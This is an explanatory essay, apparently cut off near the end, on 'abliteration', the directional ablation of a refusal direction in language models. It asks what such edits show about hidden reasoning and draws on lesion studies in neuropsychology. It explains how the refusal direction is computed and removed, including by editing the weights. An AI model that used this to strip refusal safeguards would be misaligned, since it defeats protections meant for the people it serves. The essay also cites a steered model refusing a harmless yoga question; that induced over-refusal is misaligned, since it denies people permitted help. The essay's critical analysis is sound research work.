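# What directional ablation of refusal features can and cannot show about model reasoning

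## What is a refusal direction, and what is claimed when it is removed?

Directional ablation edits a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by deleting a single direction from its internal activations. When researchers delete the direction that drives refusals, the model mostly stops refusing requests. Many people call the result an "abliterated" model, or more plainly a "refusal-ablated model". Researchers first used the method to study how refusal works. People now also cite it in arguments about what models can do, because refusal-ablated models sometimes do better than the originals on some test, which can look like evidence that refusal training had been hiding an ability.

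Developers build a chat model in two stages. First they train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, producing the base model. Then they train it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline some requests, producing the instruction-tuned model. Most refusal behaviour comes from the second stage.

### The residual stream and its directions

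Inside the network, each token position carries a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands of entries long. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds its result back in. If x is the vector when it enters a layer, the vector that leaves is

x + (attention output) + (MLP output),

where attention brings in information from other positions and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on one position at a time. The running vector is the residual stream. The picture goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes the stream as a shared channel that all the layers read from and write to. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

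A vector is also a point in a space, and directions in that space can carry meaning. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the standard example, in which subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so one direction seems to represent gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this idea. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) describes it as the hypothesis that a property or behaviour corresponds, at least approximately, to one direction, and that the further an activation lies along that direction, the more of the property is present.

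The word "approximately" matters because the same review lists features that no single direction captures. *Representations in Motion* (2026) also treats directions as changing from layer to layer, and it cites work in which they shift dramatically over a conversation.

### Finding the direction and deleting it

To find a refusal direction, researchers run an instruction-tuned model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and average the residual stream over each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two means:

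r = (mean on harmful requests) − (mean on harmless requests)

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, which points the same way but has length 1. Suppose the stream had two entries, with a harmful mean of (5, 4) and a harmless mean of (1, 4). Then r = (4, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0).

Directional ablation removes from every activation x whatever part of it lies along r̂:

x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The term r̂ᵀx is a single number, the amount of r̂ in x. If x = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), the amount is 1·3 + 0·4 = 3, the part to remove is 3·(1, 0) = (3, 0), and x' = (0, 4). The activation (−1, 4) also becomes (0, 4). Removal makes states that differ only along r̂ identical, so later layers cannot use that difference.

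Ablation also changes readings along other directions that overlap with r̂. If a later layer reads the direction (0.6, 0.8) for a purpose unrelated to refusal, its reading on (3, 4) falls from 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 = 5 to 3.2 after the ablation.

Researchers can perform this deletion while the model runs, or they can edit the weights permanently. Both methods have the same effect because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose r̂ is (1, 0), one component writes (1, 1) and another writes (2, 3), so the stream holds (3, 4). Removing the part along r̂ from the total gives (0, 4). Removing it from each contribution first gives (0, 1) and (0, 3), which also add up to (0, 4). So if an editor changes the weights of every component that writes to the stream so that none of them can write along r̂, the stream never contains anything along r̂. Experiments on the running model and on an edited copy therefore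 test the same intervention.

### The 2024 result

Nearly all later work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions and kept one that suppressed refusal when deleted, produced refusal when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour little.

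In one experiment, the unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and ablating the direction r sharply reduced their refusal rates. In another, the unmodified models typically complied with 100 harmless requests, but adding r to their activations made them refuse. One model with r added declined to list three physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, meaning that refusal largely disappears without it and that adding it causes refusal even when the request gives no reason for one. Both claims hold for the models and prompts in the experiment, and neither implies the other. Neuroscientists know this distinction from memory research. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that several studies had found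 unnecessary for retrieving memories. If experimenters had relied on those studies, they might never have found that activity there is sufficient for retrieval. When a behaviour survives the loss of a region, the region is dispensable under those conditions but may be needed under others.

The name "refusal direction" is also more specific than the calculation justifies. Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic and danger as well as in whether the model refuses them, and a difference of means captures all of these differences. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name, and they present their work as an existence proof. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that refusal involves more than one direction. It uses the same projection but does not treat it as proof of causal mediation.

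### Three claims that often travel together

All of this is about refusal. The step to reasoning comes later, and it usually comes by way of three claims that sound alike.

One claim, about compliance, is that the ablated model answers more questions. The 2024 experiments support it well, with a small reservation about measurement. Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so a useless reply that avoided those phrases counted as a non-refusal. Partly for this reason, they added a second measure, an automatic judgement of whether the content was harmful.

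Another claim is that the ablated model scores higher on a reasoning task. Often it doesn't, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found generally lower scores after ablation. Even when the score rises, the model may not be reasoning better. Suppose that on a test of 100 questions, the original model refuses 20 and gets 60 of the other 80 right, while the ablated model attempts all 100 and gets 75 right. The score rises from 60 to 75, but both models get 75% of their attempted questions right. The increase comes from attempting more questions, with no improvement in reasoning.

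A score can also rise because ablation has given the model a bias that happens to suit the test. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) had models bet on markets and found that, given identical evidence, the ablated ones bet on rising prices more often. This optimism gave them an apparent trading edge while prices were rising, but it became a disadvantage when the market turned.

The most ambitious claim is that the original model already had the reasoning ability and that refusal training was hiding it. Researchers do make this kind of claim about the unedited model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models notice when an experimenter inserts a concept into their activations. Ablating refusal raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the paper concludes that the capacity is "underelicited", meaning that ordinary use doesn't bring it out. *Theory of Mind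 and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) uses ablation to "simulate behaviour in the absence of safety fine-tuning", which treats the edited model as a stand-in for one that never had the training.

It is reasonable to suspect that safety training hides some of a model's reasoning ability. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training made reasoning models safer but less accurate on reasoning tasks. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as reasoning performance after safety training minus performance before, when the difference is negative. Safety training may have blocked the mechanisms behind the lost ability, or it may have overwritten them. Ablation can release the ability only if those mechanisms are still there but blocked.

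### What would make the latent-ability claim testable

"Reasoning" needs a definition that a high score alone doesn't satisfy. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) defines it as a search for a connection between the concepts in a question and the concepts in an answer, by way of intermediate steps. In a search, the intermediate results determine which step comes next and when to stop. A procedure that always runs the same three steps therefore doesn't qualify, however useful the steps are.

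They distinguish reasoning from two simpler ways of answering correctly, memorization and what they call comprehension, which here means association. A model can name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof from memory if the phrase "appeal to ignorance" appeared in its training data. When asked where Sammy might go if he wants to be where the people are, it can pick "populated areas" by associating those words with "people".

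By contrast, another question describes a study in which a special programme for children aged three to five improved their later chances at school. Someone concludes that a similar programme would help all children. To find the flaw, the solver has to test the options against the argument until one fits, namely that many of the other children have already received some other education. All three items are worth one mark. A familiar type of problem can also change category, since a model that has seen ten thousand school maths questions may solve the next by pattern completion. Nwadike and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check that the intermediate steps are valid and that they reflect how the model reached its answer.

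The word "latent" also needs care. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adopt the distinction in linguistics between performance and competence. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets some standard, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes a test by cheating or fails it from nerves despite being competent.

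One cause of failure they describe is "mechanistic interference", in which a network has learned a mechanism for a task but another process interrupts it. Their example is a small network trained on modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network had learned a general method, but memorized answers still spoiled its results on new sums. The latent-ability claim about refusal has the same form, except that refusal is what interferes. In the addition case, however, researchers had found the general method inside the network, so they did not have to infer it from a better score.

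A latent ability is one whose machinery is already present in the unmodified model, but which something keeps from showing in the model's ordinary behaviour.

A model's success must also come from doing the task in question. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". By "trying" they mean only that the task is the best explanation of the output. They test this behaviourally by changing the question. A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24 and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly but fail the test.

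Their account also shows why the latent-ability claim is the hardest of the three to establish. Harding and Sharadin count the prompt among the conditions, so a better prompt can reveal an ability of the same model. They identify the model by its parameters and architecture, in other words by the function it computes. Ablation changes that function, so on this view a success by the ablated model is strictly a success by another model. They admit that where to draw a model's boundary is largely a matter of convention, so this argument can't settle the question alone, but it does put the burden of proof on those who claim that the original model had the ability.

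Projection adds no knowledge or components to a model, but the ablated model may still have an ability the original lacked. Suppose a later unit receives the activation (3, 4) from the earlier example, subtracts the first entry from the second, and outputs the result if it is positive. Before ablation it outputs 1. Afterwards it receives (0, 4) and outputs 4. The unit's weights haven't changed, but it now sends a different value to everything downstream, and it may be working on inputs that never occurred in training. The ablated model's behavior could come from a computation that the original model suppressed, or from a new one made from the same components.

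To tell which, we need evidence from the unmodified model. A gentler form of elicitation (any means of getting a model to show an ability it has) can sometimes provide it. For example, a false-belief test asks what a person with mistaken information will think. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model may fail such a test because it can't answer in the required format. Its competence may still show in the probabilities it assigns to the possible completions, which can be read without editing the model.

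In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test, comparing base models with "thinking" models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The base model wrote the text, but where the two models disagreed about the next token, the researchers used the thinking model's activations to choose which of 5 to 15 vectors to add to the base model. Each vector induced one reasoning behaviour, such as checking a result or backtracking. On maths tests, this hybrid recovered roughly 76% of the gap between the two models when the thinking model had been trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when it had been trained to imitate another model's written reasoning, although both kinds of training had produced comparable scores. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore seems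 to have come from operations the base model already had, unlike most of the gain from imitation.

If reasoning is search, even the 76% does not show a latent ability to reason. The base model could perform the operations, but the thinking model determined when to use them, which the definition also requires. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a still wider gap between having the components of reasoning and being able to reason. A direction computed from a base model's activations reliably made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not have that effect.

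## What can be inferred when damage takes an ability away?

Directional ablation is a lesion, meaning damage to a working system. Neurologists have drawn conclusions about the brain from lesions since the nineteenth century, and psychologists have worked out in some detail which of those conclusions are justified. Most of this work concerns abilities that damage takes away. Damage occasionally improves performance, but improvements are harder to interpret, and reasoning about them builds on reasoning about losses.

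### From "impaired" to "needed" to "responsible"

The main appeal of lesions is that they test causes. Fellows (2012), in *Group Studies in Experimental Neuropsychology*, imagines someone deciding how much to stake at a blackjack table, who may be working out the odds and picturing how to explain a loss at home, all with a pounding heart. A brain scan can show that a region is active at that moment, but not whether it is making the decision or only driving the heartbeat. Patients with damage to that region can help distinguish these possibilities. If they decide as well as anyone else and only their heart rate fails to rise, the decision doesn't need that region.

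If people with damage to X are impaired at A, it is reasonable to infer that X is needed for A, provided that the damage caused the impairment, which is sometimes not the case. Fellows points out that frontal lobe injuries might make people impulsive, or impulsive people might have more of the accidents that cause these injuries. "Needed" also has a narrow meaning here, since a patient who fails one version of a task at one time might manage it later or in another way.

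The claim that a brain region performs an ability is much stronger than the claim that damaging the region impairs it. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) describes a region near the back of the left parietal lobe that contributes to assembling a chair, subtracting 6 from 11 and understanding the phrase "the father's brother". Damage there usually disrupts several such abilities at once. Damasceno's explanation is that they all depend on spatial reasoning. A researcher who tested only arithmetic would find a real impairment and might wrongly conclude that the region does subtraction.

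*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains that when damage to a brain region takes an ability away, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber saw two separate questions, whether other regions are also involved in that ability and whether the damaged region is also involved in other abilities. Karl Lashley's experiments on rats show that the answers can differ. Only damage to one visual area of the cortex abolished the rats' habit of telling bright from dark. Damage to that area also abolished their habit of running a maze, but so did damage of equal size anywhere else in the cortex. No other area of the cortex was necessary for telling bright from dark, but the visual area was also involved in running the maze.

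The refusal direction raises the same problem, since the loss of most refusals without it leaves open what else the model uses it for.

### Single and double dissociation

To argue that damage has a specific effect, a researcher has to show that something survived it. When damage impairs one ability and spares another, the result is a single dissociation. This does not establish that the two abilities depend on different parts of the system, because the impaired one may simply be harder. Lashley found that destroying more than about 15% of the cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed rats' ability to run a complex maze, but rats with lesions of up to 50% could still run a simpler maze without trouble. The difference in difficulty can explain this result without a special system for simple mazes.

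The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. He calls this pattern a "resource artefact". Damage reduces a resource that both tasks need, and the harder task fails first. An ablated model that fails at long proofs but still answers simple factual questions would show the same pattern, and almost any disturbance to the model could produce it.

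Teuber proposed looking for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who shows the reverse pattern of lost and spared abilities. Together, the two patients form a double dissociation. Davies illustrates this with two well-known patients, HM and KF. After surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had a left parietal injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new pairs of words normally.

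The leading theory at the time was that information enters long-term memory through short-term memory. HM's case fitted this theory, since he might have lost something extra that long-term memory requires. KF's case did not, and when his examiner, Elizabeth Warrington, first described it to Shallice, Shallice told her it was "theoretically impossible". Together, the two cases supported a model in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store that digit tests measure.

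Difficulty alone can't explain this pair, because whichever task is harder, one of the patients did well on it and badly on the easier one. But the comparison needs care. Shallice showed that two patients with opposite strengths can still have damage to one and the same system. Suppose a single system handles both naming objects and copying drawings. As damage increases, copying declines steadily, while naming holds up at first and then collapses:

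| | Naming score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with mild damage | 95 | 70 |
| Patient with severe damage | 20 | 40 |

The first patient is better at naming than copying and the second is better at copying than naming, although there is only one system. The second patient's more severe damage shows in lower scores than the first's on both tasks, which is the clue that a single system is involved. Suppose the second patient had instead scored 85 on copying. The single system would then need more damage than the first patient's to explain a naming score of 20 rather than 95, but less damage to explain a copying score of 85 rather than 70. No single level of damage can do both, as long as more damage never raises a score. The strong form of the evidence therefore requires each patient to outperform the other on one of the tasks.

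### How much a double dissociation supports

The condition that damage never raises a score can easily fail in experiments on refusal. If ablation weakens a refusal signal, the model refuses fewer harmful requests and also answers more of the exam questions it would once have declined. The original model is then better at refusing and the ablated model is better at the exam, even though the strength of one signal explains both results.

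Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue more generally that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. They propose looking for a stricter pattern called reversed association, in which the scores on two tasks rise together in one comparison, but one rises while the other falls in another. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, explain why a single process can't normally produce this pattern. If both scores depend on one quantity, and each score only rises or only falls as that quantity grows, then the two scores must always move together or always move in opposite directions. If the scores do both, at least two processes must be involved. The imaginary refusal signal doesn't produce a reversed association, because weakening it always moves refusals and exam scores in opposite directions.

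Even a reversed association does not show that two processes are independent. Dunn and Kirsner claimed that it could occur only if they were, but Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample. One process has the value p and the other has the value −p², so the first completely determines the second. A task that adds them has the score p − p², which rises from 0 to 0.25 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as p goes on to 1. Another task's score is simply p, which rises throughout. The scores first move together and then in opposite directions, even though neither process can change without the other.

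Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, objects to a different step, the inference from two dissociations to two systems. One person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns, even though the same system digests both foods, with some subtle chemical differences. Someone who knew no anatomy might wrongly conclude that people digest them in separate systems. Similarly, two mental abilities could share almost all their machinery and each have only one tiny component of its own. Damage to one or the other of those components would still produce an arbitrarily extreme double dissociation.

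In this example, though, the dissociation correctly indicates that each ability has a part of its own. Davies counts partly overlapping systems among the ordinary explanations of a double dissociation, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the two systems share no parts.

Chater's other examples are harder to answer in this way. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve standing up and using the right hand. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write, while a person with injured legs can write from a chair but can't pick fruit. The two tasks normally use the same parts of the body, and this double dissociation arises only because each task has a back-up for a different part. *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* (McClelland and Lupyan, 2003) likewise argues that contrasting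 deficits can arise in a single network.

Davies accepts that such explanations are possible. As early as 1968, Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out that the conclusion doesn't follow logically even from a double dissociation, which Teuber had said was needed for "conclusive proof". Davies thinks the same is true in other fields, because evidence never logically entails the theory that explains it. Researchers infer to the best explanation, asking which hypothesis would best account for the patients, given everything else they know. A dissociation can shift the balance between theories without proving any of them, as KF's did against the older theory of memory.

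Chater would agree with much of that. He allows that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory can't reproduce it. For example, some patients can read familiar words but not made-up ones, a pattern that some network models of reading have trouble producing. But he rejects a general rule for inferring separate systems from double dissociations. The value of a dissociation depends on which rival explanations it makes implausible, and for an ablated model those rivals include general disturbance and a changed willingness to answer.

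### The locality assumption

Both sides of that dispute mostly assume that the undamaged parts work as they did before. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the "locality" assumption and argues that it is probably not true in general.

An earlier computer model shows how inferences from damage can go wrong. Some patients lose much of their knowledge of living things but keep most of their knowledge of objects, and others show the opposite pattern. This looks like evidence for separate brain stores for the two categories. *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (Farah and McClelland, 1991) tested another possibility, which Warrington and her colleagues had suggested. We tell a leopard from similar animals mainly by how it looks, but a desk from other furniture mainly by what it is for. Damage to visual knowledge would then mostly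 affect knowledge of living things, and damage to knowledge of what things are for would mostly affect knowledge of objects.

Patients who had lost their knowledge of living things had often lost non-visual facts about them as well, which seemed to count against this idea. One patient could identify only 58% of animals from descriptions of what they do or are known for, which healthy people had rated as easy. If the damage had affected only visual knowledge, the patients should still have known these facts.

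Farah and McClelland built a network with visual units and functional units but no division between living and nonliving things. The units supported one another, so the visual part of a concept helped activate the rest. When the researchers damaged only the visual units, the network mainly lost knowledge of living things, including functional knowledge, because the intact functional units had depended heavily on the visual ones for living things. Anyone who assumed locality would have wrongly concluded that the damaged units stored functional facts about animals.

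This is a demonstration in a model, so it shows that locality can fail, but not how often it fails in the brain. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a reply to Farah, argues that many neuropsychologists had already stopped relying on the assumption, and that giving it up doesn't require accepting networks that spread each concept over many units. Davies uses a more cautious version of the assumption, in which undamaged components continue as before only as far as the damaged one allows. This version is easier to defend, but it requires the researcher to work out what the other components were receiving from the damaged one.

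### Diaschisis and compensation

The neurologist Constantin von Monakow called such effects at a distance diaschisis, which he defined in 1914 as a loss of function in intact regions that have lost their input from a damaged one. He expected the effect to wear off in most cases. According to *The Monakow Concept of Diaschisis* (Finger, Koehler and Jagella, 2004), the concept led him to insist on distinguishing between locating a symptom and locating a function. The place where damage causes a symptom need not be the place that normally performs the lost function.

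*Diaschisis* (Carrera and Tononi, 2014) describes a patient who had severe amnesia after a stroke in part of the left thalamus, deep in the brain. Scans showed reduced glucose use in the posterior cingulate cortex, which the stroke had not touched but which receives connections from the damaged part of the thalamus. The amnesia may therefore have come partly from a region with no lesion.

However, not every remote change affects behaviour. The most common form of diaschisis reduces activity in one side of the cerebellum after damage to the opposite side of the brain, and Carrera and Tononi found no definite symptoms associated with it. Estimates of how often diaschisis occurs vary widely, according to *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke*, partly because studies define it differently and scan patients at different times.

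Compensation, by contrast, hides a loss, because other parts take over the work of the damaged one or the patient finds another way to do the task. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) cites an experiment on rats with damage to the sensorimotor cortex on one side of the brain. Training in a motor skill improved the rats' reaching, but voluntary exercise did not. We would expect this result if the surviving circuits had to learn the job through practice.

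When an ability returns after damage, it is often hard to tell why. In 1861 the American physician John Call Dalton damaged the cerebellum in pigeons and saw them lose their coordination and then recover it very well. He realised that the rest of the cerebellum might have taken over the work of the missing part, or might have been doing that work all along and been only temporarily out of action. In the first case the missing part used to do something important, but in the second the early symptoms were misleading. Von Monakow usually preferred the second explanation, because he couldn't see how a region could take on new work without harming its own.

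### Skills that survive a lesion but not a sudden silencing

Otchy and colleagues found a way to distinguish between these explanations. Neuroscientists had often noticed that switching a region off briefly does more harm than destroying it, and they usually attributed this to compensation after the permanent damage. If compensation depends on practice, it can't restore a skill that the animal has had no chance to practise. The researchers therefore chose two learned skills that animals don't use in ordinary life.

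One was a lever task, in which rats earned water by pressing twice, 700 milliseconds apart. The same laboratory had already shown that trained rats could still do this after losing their motor cortex. In the new experiment, the researchers injected the motor cortex of five trained rats with a very small dose of muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. The rats' performance dropped sharply and their paw movements lost their usual form. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats permanently, and ten days afterwards it performed as it had before. In five other rats, stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill, although the same stimulation caused no visible movement in resting animals.

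The other skill was the courtship song of the zebra finch. A region called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which generates the timing of the song. Five birds with permanent damage to Nif began to sing again two days later, and their songs were much as before. Five birds that received muscimol in Nif usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults without a working HVC. The researchers also injected the same dose above Nif, closer to HVC, to check that the drug hadn't leaked into HVC. This left the song unchanged.

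They then recorded from HVC while damaging Nif on one side with an electric current. Activity in HVC fell at once and recovered over the following hours. The birds resumed singing after little more than an hour on average. Some of their first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the songs were back to normal. By the third day, the pattern of HVC activity during song differed from the original by no more than the normal drift in such recordings. The more of Nif the current destroyed, the more HVC activity changed immediately afterwards, which suggests that the loss of input from Nif caused the change.

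HVC could produce the learned song without Nif, but not in the first hours after its usual input stopped. Someone who had done only the drug experiments would therefore have concluded that Nif helps to produce the song. Otchy and colleagues call a region "instructive" when it supplies essential information or computation for a behaviour, and "permissive" when the behaviour needs the region's activity at the time but gets no essential information or computation from it. Sudden silencing can't distinguish the two. In The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, Giulio Tononi, who was not involved in the work, said that one could have suspected such effects but nobody had shown them so explicitly.

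The evidence is stronger for the birds than for the rats. The researchers could not record the remote effect in the rats because nobody had yet mapped the circuits that carry out their skill. The explanation of the recovery is less certain than the recovery itself. The researchers propose that HVC neurons adjust their own excitability until their activity returns to its usual level. A simulation of this process reproduced the slower, cut-short songs they saw in the birds, but they don't rule out other mechanisms.

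Directional ablation is more like the drug injection than the healed lesion, because it suddenly removes part of the input that a model's layers learned to work with. The finches' neurons had days to adjust. An ablated model can partly repair itself within a single forward pass, but its weights don't change unless someone trains it further. So if ablation removes an ability, the direction may have been only permissive for it.

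### Lesions that miss or exceed their target

All these arguments also depend on knowing what the lesion destroyed. Of the 11 finches in the recording experiment, only four lost more than 80% of Nif, and Otchy and colleagues based their main analysis on those four. If the analysis had included the others, some birds might have seemed to sing well without Nif when much of it remained.

Natural injuries more often damage too much. Damasceno notes that a stroke usually damages several areas of cortex and the white matter beneath them. It can therefore also cut connections between intact regions. Fellows describes the usual remedy of comparing patients whose lesions differ in extent but overlap in one small area. If they all have the same impairment, damage to the area of overlap is the most likely cause. This works less well if the patients' brains differed before the injury, or if their lesions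 tend to damage the same neighbouring structures too.

Ablation avoids part of this problem because the researcher knows exactly which direction was removed and can compare the ablated model with an otherwise identical copy. But the refusal direction may encode more than refusal, so removing exactly that direction may still remove too much.

### What any lesion inference assumes

An argument from damage to function needs the following assumptions, and each of them can fail in a language model as well as in a brain:

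- **Known extent.** The lesion removed what the researchers meant to remove, and they know what else went with it.
- **Locality.** The undamaged parts still work as they did before, or the researchers can measure how they have changed.
- **Subtraction.** The damage took something away and did not create a new way of doing the task.
- **Timing.** The result doesn't come from a temporary shock to other parts, and no other part has covered up the loss.
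- **Fair tasks.** A difference in difficulty can't explain the result, and the scores measure the ability in question rather than, say, willingness to answer.
- **Direction of effect.** If the argument relies on more damage never raising a score, that is true of the tasks in question.
- **A shared design.** The damaged system was like its comparison beforehand. This holds automatically for two copies of one model, but extending the result to other models requires them to be organised in the same way.

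## What can be inferred when damage improves performance?

Researchers who say that refusal training hides reasoning point out that scores rise when they remove something from the model. Neurologists have rarely seen damage improve performance. The best-studied case, in cats, is strong evidence that a brain can contain a working ability that doesn't show in behaviour.

### The Sprague effect

In 1966 James Sprague reported an experiment with two lesions in a cat's brain. He first removed large areas of the visual cortex on one side. Each side of the brain mostly handles the opposite side of space, so a cat with damage on the right stopped turning towards things on its left. *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuo-spatial function* (Valero-Cabré, Toba and colleagues, 2019) describes this loss as severe and permanent.

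Sprague then removed the left superior colliculus, on the side he had not yet damaged. The superior colliculi are a pair of midbrain structures that detect visual targets and direct the animal towards them. After this second lesion, the cat turned towards things on its left again. Cutting the fibres that connect the two colliculi had the same effect. *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect* describes the recovery as partial.

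The usual explanation, summarized by Dakos, Walker and colleagues (2019) in *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia*, is that the right colliculus survived the first operation but lost the excitation it normally received from the visual cortex. Inhibition from the other side of the brain then had nothing to balance it and kept the colliculus quiet. The second lesion removed that inhibition.

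This is good evidence of a suppressed ability, partly because the cats had turned to both sides before the first operation, so that ability doesn't have to be inferred from their recovery. According to *Reversing Hemianopia by Multisensory Training Under Anesthesia*, cats with this kind of blindness still turn towards sounds and touches on the blind side, so the machinery for turning works and only its visual role is lost. *Seeing without a Scene* describes experiments in which researchers observed the imbalance: the colliculus on the side of the cortical lesion was underactive and the opposite one was overactive. Cooling the overactive colliculus, which quietens it without destroying it, restored orienting.

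Dakos and colleagues restored the ability without a second lesion in three cats whose blindness on one side had been stable for at least two and a half months. Every day they presented flashes on the blind side, each paired with a sound from the same place. After seven weeks the cats responded to lights everywhere the researchers tested on that side. In later tests their accuracy there was 89% to 95%, about the same as on the good side.

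Cats that had only become more willing to run towards things might also have seemed to recover, so the researchers included trials with no light and rewarded the cats for staying where they were. They also trained the cats to ignore sounds presented alone, which the cats did 94% to 99% of the time. Seven weeks of training could have built a new ability, so this experiment would be weaker evidence on its own, but the lesion and cooling results don't depend on it.

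If refusal training hides an ability in the same way, the training corresponds to the cortical lesion and the ablation to the second lesion. The base model corresponds to the cat before surgery, and researchers would need to show that the base model had the ability.

### Gregory's radio

Sprague thought that the colliculus he removed had been inhibiting the other one. Later researchers tested this with ibotenic acid, which disables neurons but spares the fibres that pass between them. When they injected it into the same colliculus, the cats did not recover. *Seeing without a Scene* concludes that the inhibition comes from the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure, along fibres that run through the colliculus on their way to the opposite side. Sprague's lesion had cut these fibres. The cooling result is harder to explain this way, unless the cold also affected the passing fibres.

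So the lesion had released an ability, as Sprague thought, but he was wrong about which part had been suppressing it. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the psychologist Richard Gregory warns against assuming that a removed part had been suppressing whatever appears after its removal. A radio might howl when someone removes a part, but that doesn't make the part a howl suppressor. The remaining parts form "a modified total system", in which each works under new conditions. Gregory had made this argument in his first paper, at an early meeting on cybernetics, and he thought many neurologists still ignored it.

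His example shows that a part's function can't be inferred just from what happens without it. Removing the part can still have caused the howl, and some circuits do contain a component that prevents howling, whose removal would produce the same noise. An engineer has to trace the circuit to tell the two cases apart, as the researchers did with the cats.

Every component that produces the damaged radio's howl was already in the intact radio, but this doesn't mean that the intact radio had a hidden ability to howl. Likewise, if a model performs better after ablation, it doesn't follow that the intact model had a hidden ability to perform that well just because it contained the same components.

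How much an improvement after damage should worry us depends on how many kinds of damage could have caused it. Many kinds could make a radio howl, but very few would make it pick up a distant station more clearly. A cat that turns accurately towards a brief flash is more like the second case. A model that makes money in a rising market because it has become more optimistic is more like the first, since any disturbance that raised its bets would have done the same.

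Paradoxical effects can also occur in networks that don't learn after the damage. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* found them in a network of 19 artificial neurons whose connections stayed fixed. Inhibition between competing units was enough to produce a Sprague effect. The circuit responsible was clumsy, because the evolutionary procedure that designed the network added a feedback loop to cancel the influence of an input that overexcited part of it, when it could have removed the input. The result shows that ablation could in principle release something suppressed in a language model with fixed weights, although a 19-neuron network is weak evidence of how often this happens in a large one.

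### Improvements in people

Paradoxical facilitation is an improvement in performance caused by damage. The neuropsychologist Narinder Kapur reviewed cases of it in 1996, in *Paradoxical functional facilitation in brain-behaviour research*. Kapur distinguished restorative cases, in which a further lesion restores an ability that an earlier one took away, from enhancing cases, in which damage makes someone better than normal.

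The Sprague effect is restorative, and doctors have seen a few similar cases in people. *Cortical Visual Impairment in Childhood* describes an adult with a midbrain tumour who stopped neglecting the left side of space after further damage to a superior colliculus. Sajid, Parr and colleagues cite another patient in *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* (2020). This patient neglected the left side after damage to the right parietal lobe, and the neglect disappeared after a second lesion damaged an area of the left frontal lobe that controls eye movements.

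When damage improves performance, the result is harder to interpret because the person is not known to have performed so well before. For example, in a study of reasoning, *Better without (lateral) frontal cortex?*, Reverberi, Toraldo and colleagues (2005) gave matchstick puzzles to 35 patients with a single brain lesion and 23 healthy people. Each puzzle was a false equation in Roman numerals that had to be made true by moving one stick. A classic hard example is III = III + III, which is solved by turning the plus sign into a second equals sign. Few people think of this because equations normally have only one equals sign. Of the patients with damage to the lateral frontal cortex, 82% solved the hardest type of puzzle, compared with 43% of the healthy people.

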